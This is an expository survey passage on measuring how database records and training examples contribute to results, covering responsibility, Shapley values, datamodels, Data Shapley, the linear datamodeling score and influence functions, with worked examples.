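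Dependency-correctness leaves the choice between the duplicates arbitrary. A program could check for x and look for y only if x is missing. When both are present, it never reaches y, so the result gets only x's label, which is correct. A program that checks for y first gives the result only y's label. The result can't lack both labels, because if it lacks x's label, its labels must stay the same when x is removed, and without x it needs y's label. Cheney and colleagues conjectured that every function has just one minimal labeling, but "x or y" has two.

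A record can also be in the lineage of a result without being a cause of it. In the example with records p, r and s, the result (f, e), with the polynomial 2s² + rs, exists exactly when s does, so s has responsibility 1. No contingency set can make r matter, so r has responsibility 0. Meliou and colleagues prove that, in general, a record is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal combination of records that produces the answer, meaning one that contains no smaller such combination. Here {r, s} contains {s}, so only s is a cause. An ordinary database query can return the causes.

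They demonstrate responsibility on a film database. A user asks for the genres of films directed by someone named Burton, expecting Tim Burton's gothic fantasies, and is surprised to get Music and Musical as well. The combined lineage of these two answers has 137 records, too many to read through. Ranking the causes of "Musical" by responsibility puts four records at the top, with 1/3 each: the film *Sweeney Todd*, which is Tim Burton's only musical, and the directors Tim, David and Humphrey Burton. The user can then see that the query matched three people with the same surname. Humphrey Burton's *Manon Lescaut* is much lower, at 1/5, because deleting it would change the answer only if one first deleted two of his other musicals and the records for David and Tim.

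The user also decides which records count as possible causes, and the analysis treats the rest as fixed. This choice can change the scores. In the example of the duplicates, if y is fixed, x is no longer a cause of the result, because y guarantees it.

Finding a smallest contingency set can be much harder than finding the causes. Fast algorithms exist if the query joins tables in a chain, each sharing columns only with its neighbors, because the task is then like finding the fewest pipes to cut to stop water flowing through a network. If three tables are joined in a triangle, computing responsibility is NP-hard, so a fast algorithm that always works is very unlikely to exist.

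### The Shapley value of a record

Responsibility applies to answers that are either there or not. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a group of players, also works for numbers. Livshits, Bertossi and colleagues (2019), in *The Shapley Value of Tuples in Query Answering*, treat the records as the players and the query result as the winnings. They add the records one at a time in random order. The Shapley value of a record t is the average change in the result at the moment t arrives. With n records in the database D, and q(B) for the result on a subset B,

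Shapley(t) = Σ over B ⊆ D∖{t} of [ |B|! (n − |B| − 1)! / n! ] · ( q(B ∪ {t}) − q(B) ).

The fraction is the probability that the records in B, and no others, arrive before t. For a yes-or-no query, "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0.

Shapley proved that this is the only rule under which the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and each player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of that player's shares in the two games.

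The last property makes some cases simple. Livshits and colleagues give the example of a table of researchers whose papers have 40 citations in total. Alice wrote two papers alone, with 20 citations between them. Cathy wrote one alone, with 12, and another with Bob and David, with 8. Each paper's citations are split equally among its authors, so Alice gets 20, Cathy 12 + 8/3, and Bob and David 8/3 each. Deleting Bob would not lower the total, because his paper has two other authors in the table.

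With the duplicates x and y, whichever record arrives first produces the result, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2, the same as its responsibility. The two measures part ways if the result needs both records:

| Polynomial | Record | Effect of deleting it alone | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + y | x | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| xy | x | result disappears | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2s² + rs | r | none | 0 | 0 |
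| 2s² + rs | s | result disappears | 1 | 1 |

A record with a Shapley value of 1/2 may thus either have a substitute or be indispensable but need one other record to produce the result. The polynomial and responsibility both distinguish these cases. The scores also depend on which behavior is measured. If it is the number of copies of (f, e) rather than its presence, r does contribute. With one copy of each record, there are three copies of the result, and the Shapley values are 5/2 for s and 1/2 for r.

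### Which queries have easy Shapley values

The formula sums over every subset of the records, which is hopeless to do directly for a large table. Whether a shortcut exists depends on the query. Compare two questions about the researchers:

- Does any listed author have a publication?
- Does any listed author have a publication that appears in the citation table?

The question about publications alone is easy. One can group the records by author, count the subsets in each group for which the answer is "yes", and combine the counts, because the groups don't affect one another. This no longer works when the question also involves citations, because a paper can have several authors and an author several papers, so the records of different authors are linked.

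The general test depends on which tables contain each value that a query has to match or fill in, such as an author's name or a paper's title. A query is called hierarchical if, for any two of these values, the tables containing one include all the tables containing the other, or no table contains both. In the easy question, names appear in both tables and titles only in the publication table, so the query is hierarchical. In the hard question, names appear in the author and publication tables, and titles appear in the publication and citation tables. This query is not hierarchical, because the two values share the publication table but each also appears in a table without the other.

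Livshits and colleagues prove a dichotomy for yes-or-no queries that join tables and use each table at most once. If the query is hierarchical, an algorithm can compute exact Shapley values in polynomial time. Otherwise, the problem is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which computer scientists consider harder than finding one. In *When is Shapley Value Computation a Matter of Counting?*, Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade (2023) explain much of this result by showing that, for many kinds of queries, computing Shapley values is equivalent to counting how many subsets of each size give a "yes". They also extend the dichotomy to some queries that use a table more than once, though it was still a conjecture for all unions of such queries.

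Approximate values are much easier to compute. One draws random orderings and counts how often adding t changes the answer from "no" to "yes". By a standard bound, about 18,000 orderings are enough to come within 0.01 of the true value with 95% confidence, regardless of the database's size. Each ordering requires running the query twice. In Data Shapley, the machine-learning version of the idea, each ordering would require training the model twice, which is a serious obstacle.

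### When the scores disagree

A third score, the causal effect, is how much the presence of t raises the probability of the answer when every other record is included independently with probability 1/2. Livshits and colleagues show that it equals the Banzhaf index, another measure from game theory. The score is 1/2 for each of two duplicates and halves with each further copy. For each of forty copies it is 1/2³⁹, or about two in a trillion, while the responsibility and the Shapley value are still 1/40.

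The scores can also differ when the records play unequal roles. Suppose the records are roads that form three routes between two towns: a direct road, a route of two roads and a route of three. For the answer that the towns are connected, all six roads have responsibility 1/3. The Shapley values are 35/60 for the direct road, 8/60 for each road on the two-road route and 3/60 for each on the three-road route. Bertossi (2023), in *From Database Repairs to Causality in Databases and Beyond*, calls the equal responsibilities possibly counterintuitive, since the direct road connects the towns by itself. But they make sense to someone who wants to cut the towns off from each other, because that takes three closures and any of the six roads can be one of them.

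So far the scores have only differed in size or produced ties. Azúa and Bertossi (2025), in *Alignment of Explanation Scores in Data Management*, look for cases in which two scores rank a pair of records in opposite orders. The following example has the same structure as one of theirs. A delivery firm can operate if at least one city has both a driver and a van. Antwerp has one driver and two vans, Bruges has two drivers and four vans, and Charleroi has one van and no driver.

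| Record | Responsibility | Causal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver in Antwerp | 1/3 | 0.223 | 0.159 |
| A van in Antwerp | 1/4 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| A van in Bruges | 1/5 | 0.059 | 0.067 |
| The van in Charleroi | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A van in Antwerp matters more than a van in Bruges by responsibility and causal effect, but less by Shapley value. The Bruges van has lower responsibility because it has three substitutes, while the Antwerp van has only one. However, the Bruges van has two possible drivers instead of one. The Shapley value gives subsets of every size the same total weight, including very small ones. When only a few records are present, substitutes are unlikely to be among them, so a second possible driver helps. Causal effect instead includes each record by a coin flip, which mostly produces subsets with about half the records, where substitutes are common.

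Azúa and Bertossi prove that responsibility and causal effect never conflict in this way for queries that join two tables or have one of a few other simple forms. For every other query that uses each table at most once, the two measures conflict on some database, if we can treat some of its records as fixed. The example of the drivers and vans involves only two tables, so the Shapley value can conflict with both measures even for queries that join two tables.

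They also prove that all three scores are zero for exactly the same records. So for these queries, the same records count as causes under all three scores, and only their ranking can differ.

That agreement depends on the queries being monotone. The earlier query for cities with exactly one employee is not monotone. If New York's employees are John and Paul, adding the first puts New York in the output, and adding the second removes it. Each man is equally likely to be added first, so his changes of +1 and −1 average to a Shapley value of 0, although deleting either man would change the output. Training is not monotone either, so a training unit with a Shapley value of 0 may still have a large effect on the model.

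### Choosing a measure

Dependency labels are most useful for ruling out inputs. If an output lacks an input's label, a system does not need to recompute the output when that input changes, and a person tracing an error in the output does not need to check that input.

Responsibility is useful to someone who wants to remove a result. Database researchers call it a "repair" when a database that breaks its own rules is restored with as little change as possible. Bertossi explains that if an unwanted answer is treated as a broken rule, deleting a most responsible record along with its smallest contingency set is a repair with the fewest possible deletions. A developer who wanted to get a false birthday out of a model by deleting as little training data as possible would be looking for the same kind of repair.

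Some deletions may not be allowed, though. In one of his examples, a university database lists John under the computing department and as the teacher of two computing courses. Each course record has responsibility 1/2 for the answer that John teaches something. If a rule requires anyone listed under a department to teach a course in it, deleting both courses would break the rule unless John's department record were deleted too. The smallest contingency set therefore grows to two records, and each course record's responsibility falls to 1/3. The department record affects the responsibility of the course records even though it is not itself a cause of the answer.

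The Shapley value is the natural choice for dividing a payment, because the shares add up to the total and duplicates split theirs equally. Responsibilities need not add up to any particular total, and those of the six roads add up to 2. But the properties that single out the Shapley value come from the problem of sharing winnings, which is different from the problem of explaining a result. Bertossi considers it an open question which properties an explanation score should have, and suggests that a different list might lead to an undiscovered score.

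## Behavior as a function of the training set: datamodels and Data Shapley

Responsibility and the Shapley value can both be applied to the retraining function F(S), but computing each value of F takes at least one training run. Researchers therefore compute F for a sample of subsets and estimate the rest.

### Fitting a datamodel

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, treated F as something that a second, much simpler model could learn. A datamodel predicts a behavior from a list of which training examples were included. To build one for a given test image, they took four steps:

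1. They chose an inclusion rate α, the share of the training set to keep.
2. They drew many random subsets of that size and trained a model from scratch on each.
3. They recorded each model's margin on the test image, which is its raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer.
4. They fitted a constant θ₀ and a weight θᵢ for each training example, so that θ₀ plus the weights of the included examples came as close as possible to the recorded margins.

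The fit also penalizes large weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This assumes that each prediction depends on fairly few examples. A fit to 10,000 trained models with the penalty predicted results for new subsets better than a fit to 300,000 models without it.

The main experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of the training set. Each network took 17 seconds to train, so training them all would take one graphics processor about two months. Counting other inclusion rates and a second dataset of satellite images, they trained about four million networks. They reused the same networks for every test image, so a datamodel for one more image required only another regression.

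To test the fit, they drew new subsets, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. This correlation pools all the test images, so it partly reflects that some images are easier than others whatever the subset. But the relation was also close to linear for the individual images they plotted.

A harder test is to remove chosen images from the full training set instead of keeping a random half. When 10 to 1,280 images, picked in several ways, were removed, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on the satellite images. A function fitted on random halves predicted quite well the changes that occur when 97% or more of the data remains.

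### Removals that flip a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues also asked how few training images they could remove to make models misclassify a given test image. They could not try every subset, so they used the datamodel to choose which images to remove. They removed the 10 images with the largest weights, then 20, then 40 and so on, retraining each time. They then estimated how many removals would bring the average margin to zero, and added 20% to that number to be safe.

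For about half of 300 random test images, removing 200 to 250 training images, at most 0.5% of the training set, was enough to flip the prediction. For a fifth, removing fewer than 40 was enough, while the best alternative way of choosing images needed more than 600 removals to flip the same share. Retraining without the chosen images confirmed the flip in over 90% of the 300 cases. Mislabeling images was even more effective than removing them. For half of the test images, mislabeling 35 training images chosen for the purpose flipped the prediction.

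Later methods avoid training a huge pool of models. The algorithms in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) start from a trained model and use the gradient and curvature of its loss to estimate how a prediction would change without particular examples. They return an empty set when the search fails, even though a suitable set of examples to remove may still exist.

These sets are closely related to contingency sets. Suppose R is the smallest set whose removal flips a prediction. Removing all of R except one image t does not change the prediction, but removing t as well flips it. The rest of R is therefore a contingency set for t, and every image in R has responsibility 1/|R|.

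A set found by search may not be the smallest, in which case it supports weaker conclusions. If removing 40 images flips a prediction, one can remove them one at a time until it first flips. The last image removed has a contingency set of at most 39 images, so its responsibility is at least 1/40. The others may not be causes at all. Since training is not monotone, removing more images could also flip the prediction back, which can't happen with a positive query.

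### What the inclusion rate does to a score

The weights in a datamodel depend on α. For example, suppose x and y are copies of one training page, each included independently with probability α. The behavior is 1 if the model gives a certain answer and 0 if it doesn't, and the model gives that answer whenever it is trained on at least one copy.

Because the inclusions are independent, the best-fitting weight for x is the average behavior with x minus the average behavior without it. With x, the behavior is always 1. Without x, it is 1 only when y is there, so it averages α. The weight is therefore

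θₓ = 1 − α.

At α = 1/2, each of the two duplicates gets a weight of 1/2. At α = 0.99, each gets 0.01, and someone reading the weights would conclude that the page hardly matters. With forty copies, each gets (1 − α)³⁹. If the model instead needs two different pages together, the same calculation gives each a weight of α.

| Weight of one page | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two duplicates | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
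| One of two pages needed together | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| One of forty copies | 0.016 | about 2 in a trillion | practically 0 |

At α = 1/2, the rate most researchers use, a page that has a substitute gets the same weight as an indispensable page. The Shapley value also weights the two equally.

*Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin et al., 2026) shows that several familiar scores come from a single curve. For a training unit i, let g(t) be the average change in F when i joins a random set that contains each of the other units with probability t. Then g(1) is the effect of removing i alone from the full training set, g(1/2) is the Banzhaf index, and the average of g(t) over t from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. If each unit is included independently with probability α, the weight of i in the best linear datamodel is g(α).

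For the two duplicates, g(t) = 1 − t, and for forty copies, g(t) = (1 − t)³⁹. These formulas reproduce the examples' earlier scores. The scores differ because they describe different interventions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which intervention it describes.

Ilyas and colleagues reached a similar view by considering a typical photo of a plane against a blue sky. Large subsets always contain enough similar photos that no single one gets much weight. Smaller subsets sometimes leave out the whole group, and the fit then divides the effect among its members. In one case, a datamodel with α = 10% picked out near-duplicates of a test image that the one with α = 50% missed. Larger subsets work better for an unusual image that depends on only a few training photos, because small subsets leave out so much else that the fit can't single those few out.

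### The terms that a linear fit drops

For the duplicates at α = 1/2, the best linear function is 1/4 + x/2 + y/2, where x and y are 1 if the copy is included and 0 if not. The four possible subsets are equally likely:

| Copies included | Actual behavior | Linear prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| x only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y only | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

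The behavior equals 1 with probability 3/4, so its variance is 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The linear function is always off by 1/4, so its mean squared error is 1/16. It explains the remaining 2/16, which is two-thirds of the variance. In general, it explains a fraction 2(1 − α)/(2 − α) of the variance, which drops to 18% at α = 0.9.

Harmonic analysis, which splits a function into uncorrelated parts, identifies what is missing. Let X be 1 if x is included and −1 if not, and define Y likewise. Then

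F = 3/4 + X/4 + Y/4 − XY/4.

The last three terms are uncorrelated over random subsets, so the variance is the sum of their squared coefficients, 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16. The linear fit keeps the X and Y terms but drops the XY term, which represents the copies' redundancy.

In *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022) apply this to any retraining function. F has 2ᴺ terms, one for each subset of the N training examples. First-order terms involve one example, second-order terms involve two, and so on. At any inclusion rate, once the variables are rescaled, the best linear datamodel consists of the constant and the first-order terms. Its squared error is the sum of the squared coefficients of all the other terms. They also show that the penalty on large weights shrinks each first-order coefficient and sets the small ones to zero,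 so an example with a weight of zero may still have a small effect.

One can estimate the size of the dropped part without fitting a datamodel, by training models on pairs of overlapping subsets and averaging the product of each pair's outputs. A term of order k is scaled by ρᵏ in this average, where ρ is the correlation between the two subsets, so higher-order terms fade faster as the overlap shrinks. Averages at a few values of ρ are enough to estimate the contributions of the constant, the first-order terms and the rest. The number of models needed depends on the accuracy wanted, not on the size of the training set.

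Saunshi and colleagues tried this on 1,000 test images. For almost half, the dropped terms made up less than 10% of the total. But that total includes the square of the average behavior, so an image that every model classifies confidently counts as well explained. The duplicates would also fall below 10%. Their dropped term is 1/16 and their total is 3/4, which gives about 8%, although the linear fit misses a third of the variation.

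Ilyas and colleagues admitted that they had little justification for expecting a linear function to work. Saunshi and colleagues suggest that the choice of which behavior to predict helps. Suppose ten similar training photos each add 1 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of being right to the probability of being wrong. With all ten photos, the log-odds are 7 and the model is right with probability 0.9991. Removing one photo lowers that probability by 0.0016, so adding up ten separate removals predicts a drop of 0.016. Removing all ten actually lowers the log-odds to −3 and the probability to 0.05, a drop of 0.95. The ten effects do add up exactly on the log-odds scale, which is similar to the margin used in *Datamodels*.

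They also prove that in the other case, the effect of removing a group of examples can exceed the sum of the individual effects by a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the group. This can happen if a model is right exactly when more than half of a set of relevant examples is present, and α is above 1/2. The gap matters when explaining an answer, because a user of the chatbot in the bridge example sees "1932", not a margin. Forty pages may contribute almost additively to the log-odds of "1932", but the answer changes only when the log-odds fall far enough.

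### Datamodels with interactions

One could add a weight for every pair or triple of examples, but the number of weights grows very fast, and forty copies would need terms of order forty. Heidari and colleagues use products instead. The retraining function for forty copies is

F = 1 − (1 − z₁)(1 − z₂)…(1 − z₄₀),

where each z is 1 if that copy is included. Written out as a sum, this has a trillion terms, but it takes only a constant and one product. Their datamodels are sums of a few such products, or similar compact forms, which they fit to the results of retraining.

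Heidari and colleagues tested their datamodels on small transformers that learned to chain additions, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Each problem depended on two rules from the removable data, and three interchangeable groups of training examples taught each rule. Ideally, a model can solve a problem if it was trained on at least one group for the first rule (a₁, a₂ or a₃) and at least one for the second (b₁, b₂ or b₃). A database would derive this condition from the query and record it as the polynomial (a₁ + a₂ + a₃)(b₁ + b₂ + b₃). Heidari and colleagues had to recover it from the outcomes of 1,024 training runs, out of nearly 17 million possible subsets of the 24 groups. Their best datamodel had about a ninth of the linear datamodel's squared error on new subsets, and was about twice as accurate at predicting the effect of removing all the groups that teach one rule.

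They built that task to have strong interactions. When they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, on documents that link sports to music, a linear datamodel explained 58% of the variance on new subsets. One of their own models explained 67%, and an average of several explained 73%. In a news classification task, a method designed to estimate Shapley values had less than half the error of their method. The advantage of modeling interactions seems to depend heavily on how redundant the data is. These experiments also had at most 24 groups of training data to remove, far fewer than the number of documents in a pretraining corpus.

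### Data Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, apply the Shapley value to the retraining function. They were interested in paying people for their data, such as patients whose records train a diagnostic model. The behavior is usually a performance score, such as accuracy on test cases. They require a fair valuation to satisfy three of Shapley's four properties: an example that never changes the score has zero value, interchangeable examples have equal values, and an example's value for a sum of scores is the sum of its values for each score. They leave out the fourth property, that the values of all the examples add up to the total.

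They state that only the Shapley value meets these conditions, up to a constant factor, but the Banzhaf index meets them too. If a model needs only one of three identical pages, the Banzhaf index gives each page 1/4 and the Shapley value gives each 1/3. Ruling out the Banzhaf index requires the fourth property, which they omit.

The parcel model is small enough for an exact calculation. The behavior is again the predicted price of a 2 kg parcel, which is €5 after training on all three examples. The calculation also uses the untrained model's prediction, which is €0 if the slope starts at 0 and €4 if it starts at 2.

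| Example | Contribution to the full set | Shapley value, starting slope 0 | Shapley value, starting slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −€0.20 | €0.77 | −€0.57 |
| B | −€2.00 | −€0.13 | −€1.47 |
| C | €1.00 | €4.37 | €3.03 |

Changing the starting slope changes example A's value from positive to negative, even though training on all three examples still produces the same model. With a starting slope of 0, example B's value is close to zero, but removing B raises the price by €2.

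One has to be careful about reading Data Shapley as a causal claim. It measures the average causal effect of adding an example to a random set of random size. But someone with a finished model usually wants to know what would happen if the example were missing from the full training set, and most of the sets in the average are very different from the full one.

The usual approximation makes this gap wider. Ghorbani and Zou sample random orderings of the training examples and retrain after adding each one. Once performance is close to that of the full set, they stop and count every later contribution in that ordering as zero. This saves many training runs but discards the contributions that examples make to a nearly complete training set.

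Data Shapley worked well for judging data quality in Ghorbani and Zou's experiments. Mislabeled examples tended to have the lowest values, so a person checking from the lowest value up found them early. Checking by removal effect worked reasonably well for one of three models and about as badly as random checking for the other two. Ghorbani and Zou also valued data from 22 British health centers for predicting colon cancer, and Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value. Age was the strongest predictor in the population as a whole, but Nottingham patients with and without the diagnosis did not differ significantly in age, which they suspect is why the data did harm.

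*Efficient computation and analysis of distributional Shapley values* (2020) raises another objection, that the values belong to one fixed dataset and ignore the randomness in how data is collected. Adding a copy of a page, for example, can halve the original's value, even though the page itself hasn't changed. The distributional Shapley value averages over datasets drawn from the same source, so it depends less on which data happened to be collected, but it is also less specific to the dataset that trained a particular model.

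According to *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024), people increasingly treated Data Shapley as a standard tool for evaluating data quality, especially in healthcare. But examples that are valuable individually do not necessarily make a good training set together. In another task by Heidari and colleagues, a problem required three rules, and two interchangeable groups of examples taught each rule. Ideally, all six groups have the same Shapley value, so choosing the top three means choosing three at random, and 8 of the 20 possible choices (40%) cover all three rules. With values from datamodels fitted on their largest number of training runs, the best method reached 60%. When they used the datamodels to rank whole sets of four groups, several ranked a set covering all three rules first every time.

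### The linear datamodeling score

Most attribution methods give each training example one score per behavior and never compute F. Researchers usually check these scores with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), introduced by *TRAK* (2023), a paper on a gradient-based method. They draw M random subsets, each typically half the training set, and train several models on each subset. For every subset S, the prediction G(S) is the sum of the scores of the examples in S, and the true value F(S) is the average behavior of the models trained on S. The LDS is the rank correlation between G and F across the subsets, averaged over many test questions.

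*RL-IF* (2026) points out that adding up scores assumes that effects are roughly additive. The duplicates violate this assumption, so even the best additive scores, 1/2 for each copy, reach a correlation of only 0.82 over their four subsets. A method that returned the true removal effects would score both copies 0 and predict no differences between the subsets. A low LDS may therefore mean that the scores are poor, that the behavior is not additive, or that the scores correctly measure a different quantity.

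A high LDS is good evidence that the scores, added together, put random subsets of that size in nearly the right order. It is much weaker evidence about single examples. If a method gives one duplicate 0.9 and the other 0.1, the correlation falls only from 0.82 to 0.77. If a method is perfect on an additive behavior except that it misses one example that accounts for 5% of the variance, the correlation is still √0.95, or about 0.97. Most examples account for far less than 5%, so a method could be wrong about any one of them with almost no effect on its LDS. The LDS also compares only rankings, so multiplying every attribution score by a thousand would leave it unchanged.

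Training noise also limits the score. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that if one averages R models per subset, the ordinary correlation comes out as the noise-free one divided by √(1 + λ/R). Here λ is the variance due to the random seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. They measured λ on three common benchmarks, and the formula then gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect on a typical test question:

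| Benchmark | λ | Ceiling with 1 model per subset | Ceiling with 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI (text classification) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 (language modeling) | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Rank correlations differ slightly from these figures, but a score of 0.7 is close to the limit on CIFAR-10 and well short of it on WikiText-2. On CIFAR-10, the random seed changes a typical margin more than the choice of which half of the data to train on, so even perfect knowledge of the average F would leave most of the variation between individual models unexplained.

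Vary and colleagues estimate λ from two models per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-model score with two to five times fewer training runs. A separate correction for using a limited number of subsets makes 32 subsets as accurate as 96. The test still takes a lot of computation. *Bergson* (2026), which presents an open-source attribution library, used 400 retrainings to compare four attribution methods on GPT-2, and those only fine-tuned an existing small model.

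For frontier models, *LoRIF* (2026) calls the LDS intractable and recommends the tail-patch score instead. This score is the increase in a text's probability after the finished model takes one more gradient step on the training examples that a method ranks highest for that text. Where both scores could be computed, they agreed closely for all but one of the methods compared. But the tail-patch score measures the effect of seeing the examples again rather than the effect of never having seen them, which the LDS measures. One more step on any of the forty pages about the bridge could make "1932" more likely, even if the model would have given the same answer without that page.

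## Influence functions and their descendants

An influence function replaces retraining with a derivative, so it needs one training run rather than the thousands needed to fit a datamodel. The derivative is the rate at which a model's behavior changes as the weight of one training example changes slightly. Extrapolating that rate to zero weight estimates the effect of removing the example. The technique comes from robust statistics, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

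### Deriving the formula

Let J(θ) be the average loss over N training examples when the parameters are θ, and let θ* be the parameters that minimize it. Now give one example z some extra weight ε, so that training minimizes

J(θ) + ε L(z, θ),

where L(z, θ) is the loss on z. Call the new optimum θ(ε). The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to 0. The first term becomes H·dθ/dε, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J. The second becomes ∇L(z, θ*). Solving for dθ/dε gives

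dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*),

and by the chain rule, a behavior f changes at the rate

I(z) = df/dε = −∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*).

Read from the right, the formula starts with −∇L(z, θ*), the direction in which a training step on z would move the parameters. If the model already fits z perfectly, this gradient is zero and so is the influence. H⁻¹ accounts for the rest of the training data. The same gradient barely shifts the optimum in directions where the average loss rises steeply, but shifts it a long way in flat directions. ∇f then converts the shift in parameters into a change in behavior.

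A positive score means more weight on z raises f. Deleting z corresponds to ε = −1/N, so the predicted effect of deletion is −I(z)/N. Sign conventions vary. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) takes the loss on the model's own prediction as f and reverses the sign, so a positive score means the model would be less confident without the example.

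### Two examples with numbers

Suppose the model is a single number θ, fitted to the values 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The optimum is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. For the value 10, the gradient is 4 − 10 = −6, so dθ/dε = 6. Deleting that value corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the estimated new optimum is 4 − 6/4 = 2.5. The actual new optimum is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The derivative is exact. The error comes from following a straight line when the optimum moves along the curve θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Deleting the 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, but the formula still divides by the full curvature. For a mean, the predicted change from deleting k of N values is always (N − k)/N of the true change. This hardly matters for one deletion out of a million, but when half the data is deleted, every prediction is half the size it should be. The predictions would still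 rank all deletions of that size perfectly, so the LDS would be 1.

The parcel model shows that even one deletion can be large:

| Deleted example | Predicted change in price | True change |
|---|---|---|
| A | +€0.17 | +€0.20 |
| B | +€0.67 | +€2.00 |
| C | −€0.83 | −€1.00 |

B matters most, although the formula gives C the largest effect. B is the only 2 kg parcel and accounts for two-thirds of the curvature, so the formula gives only a third of B's actual effect.

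### What fails in neural networks

The derivation assumed that there is a single optimum, that training reached it, and that the change in weight is small.

Neural networks usually have many optima. For a small example of the problem, suppose the mean is written as a sum of two parameters, a + b. Then (4, 0), (1, 3) and endless other pairs fit equally well, and H is a 2 × 2 matrix of ones, which has no inverse. The formula is undefined even though the data determine the sum. The assumption of convergence also often fails, because developers stop training early to save money or avoid overfitting. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that H can then even be indefinite, meaning that the loss curves downward in some directions.

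Researchers get around this by replacing H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the network as linear. For the usual losses, G has no negative curvature. They also add a small damping term λ to its diagonal to make it invertible. In the example with a + b, λ = 0.1 gives a derivative of 5.71 for the sum, close to the correct 6.

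These repairs make the formula computable, but they also change what it estimates. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and actual retraining into five parts:

- The formula describes retraining from the finished model, not from the original starting point.
- Damping penalizes parameters for moving away from their current values.
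- If training stopped early, retraining also changes the model simply by training it for longer.
- The formula follows a straight line.
- Software solves the equations with H or G only approximately.

In their neural networks, the first three parts were much larger than the last two. They then defined a quantity without those three differences, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). If θˢ stands for the finished model's parameters, the PBRF is the θ that minimizes

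(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖², with ε = 1/N for a deletion.

Dᵢ measures how far the prediction on training example i has moved from the finished model's prediction. The PBRF thus describes an edit to the finished model that makes it worse on z while keeping its parameters and its predictions on the training data close to their original values.

To compare the candidates, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, from networks that classify handwritten digits. These are the rank correlations between the influence estimates and each alternative:

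| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

The individual figures are rough because there were so few deletions, but the estimates were essentially unrelated to the results of retraining from scratch. All five parts were small for logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions.

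Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. They argue that finding mislabeled examples, for instance, doesn't require knowing the effect of retraining, and that the effect of longer training is a nuisance anyway. That seems right for debugging. The PBRF is less helpful for determining whether a chatbot would have given the wrong date for a bridge if a page had never been in its training data, because it starts from a model that has already learned the date and holds the model's predictions on the other thirty-nine pages in place.

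### Making it affordable for large models

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, and its block of the Hessian has a trillion entries. Kronecker-factored curvature (K-FAC) makes this manageable by using the structure of the gradient. If the layer multiplies an input vector a by its weights, and δ is the gradient at its output, then the gradient for the weights is δaᵀ. K-FAC approximates the block by A ⊗ S, where A is the average of aaᵀ, S is the average of δδᵀ, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one matrix by every entry of the other. A and S have a million entries each, and the inverse of the approximated block is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. A refinement called EK-FAC keeps the directions given by this factorization but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients of individual examples.

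In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to compute influence in language models. They checked their estimates against the PBRF rather than retraining, which tested the quality of the approximation but not the gap that Bae and colleagues had found. Model size is becoming less of an obstacle. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran several gradient-based methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters using four GPUs. They measured speed on 512 training sequences and did not test whether the scores predict the results of retraining at that scale.

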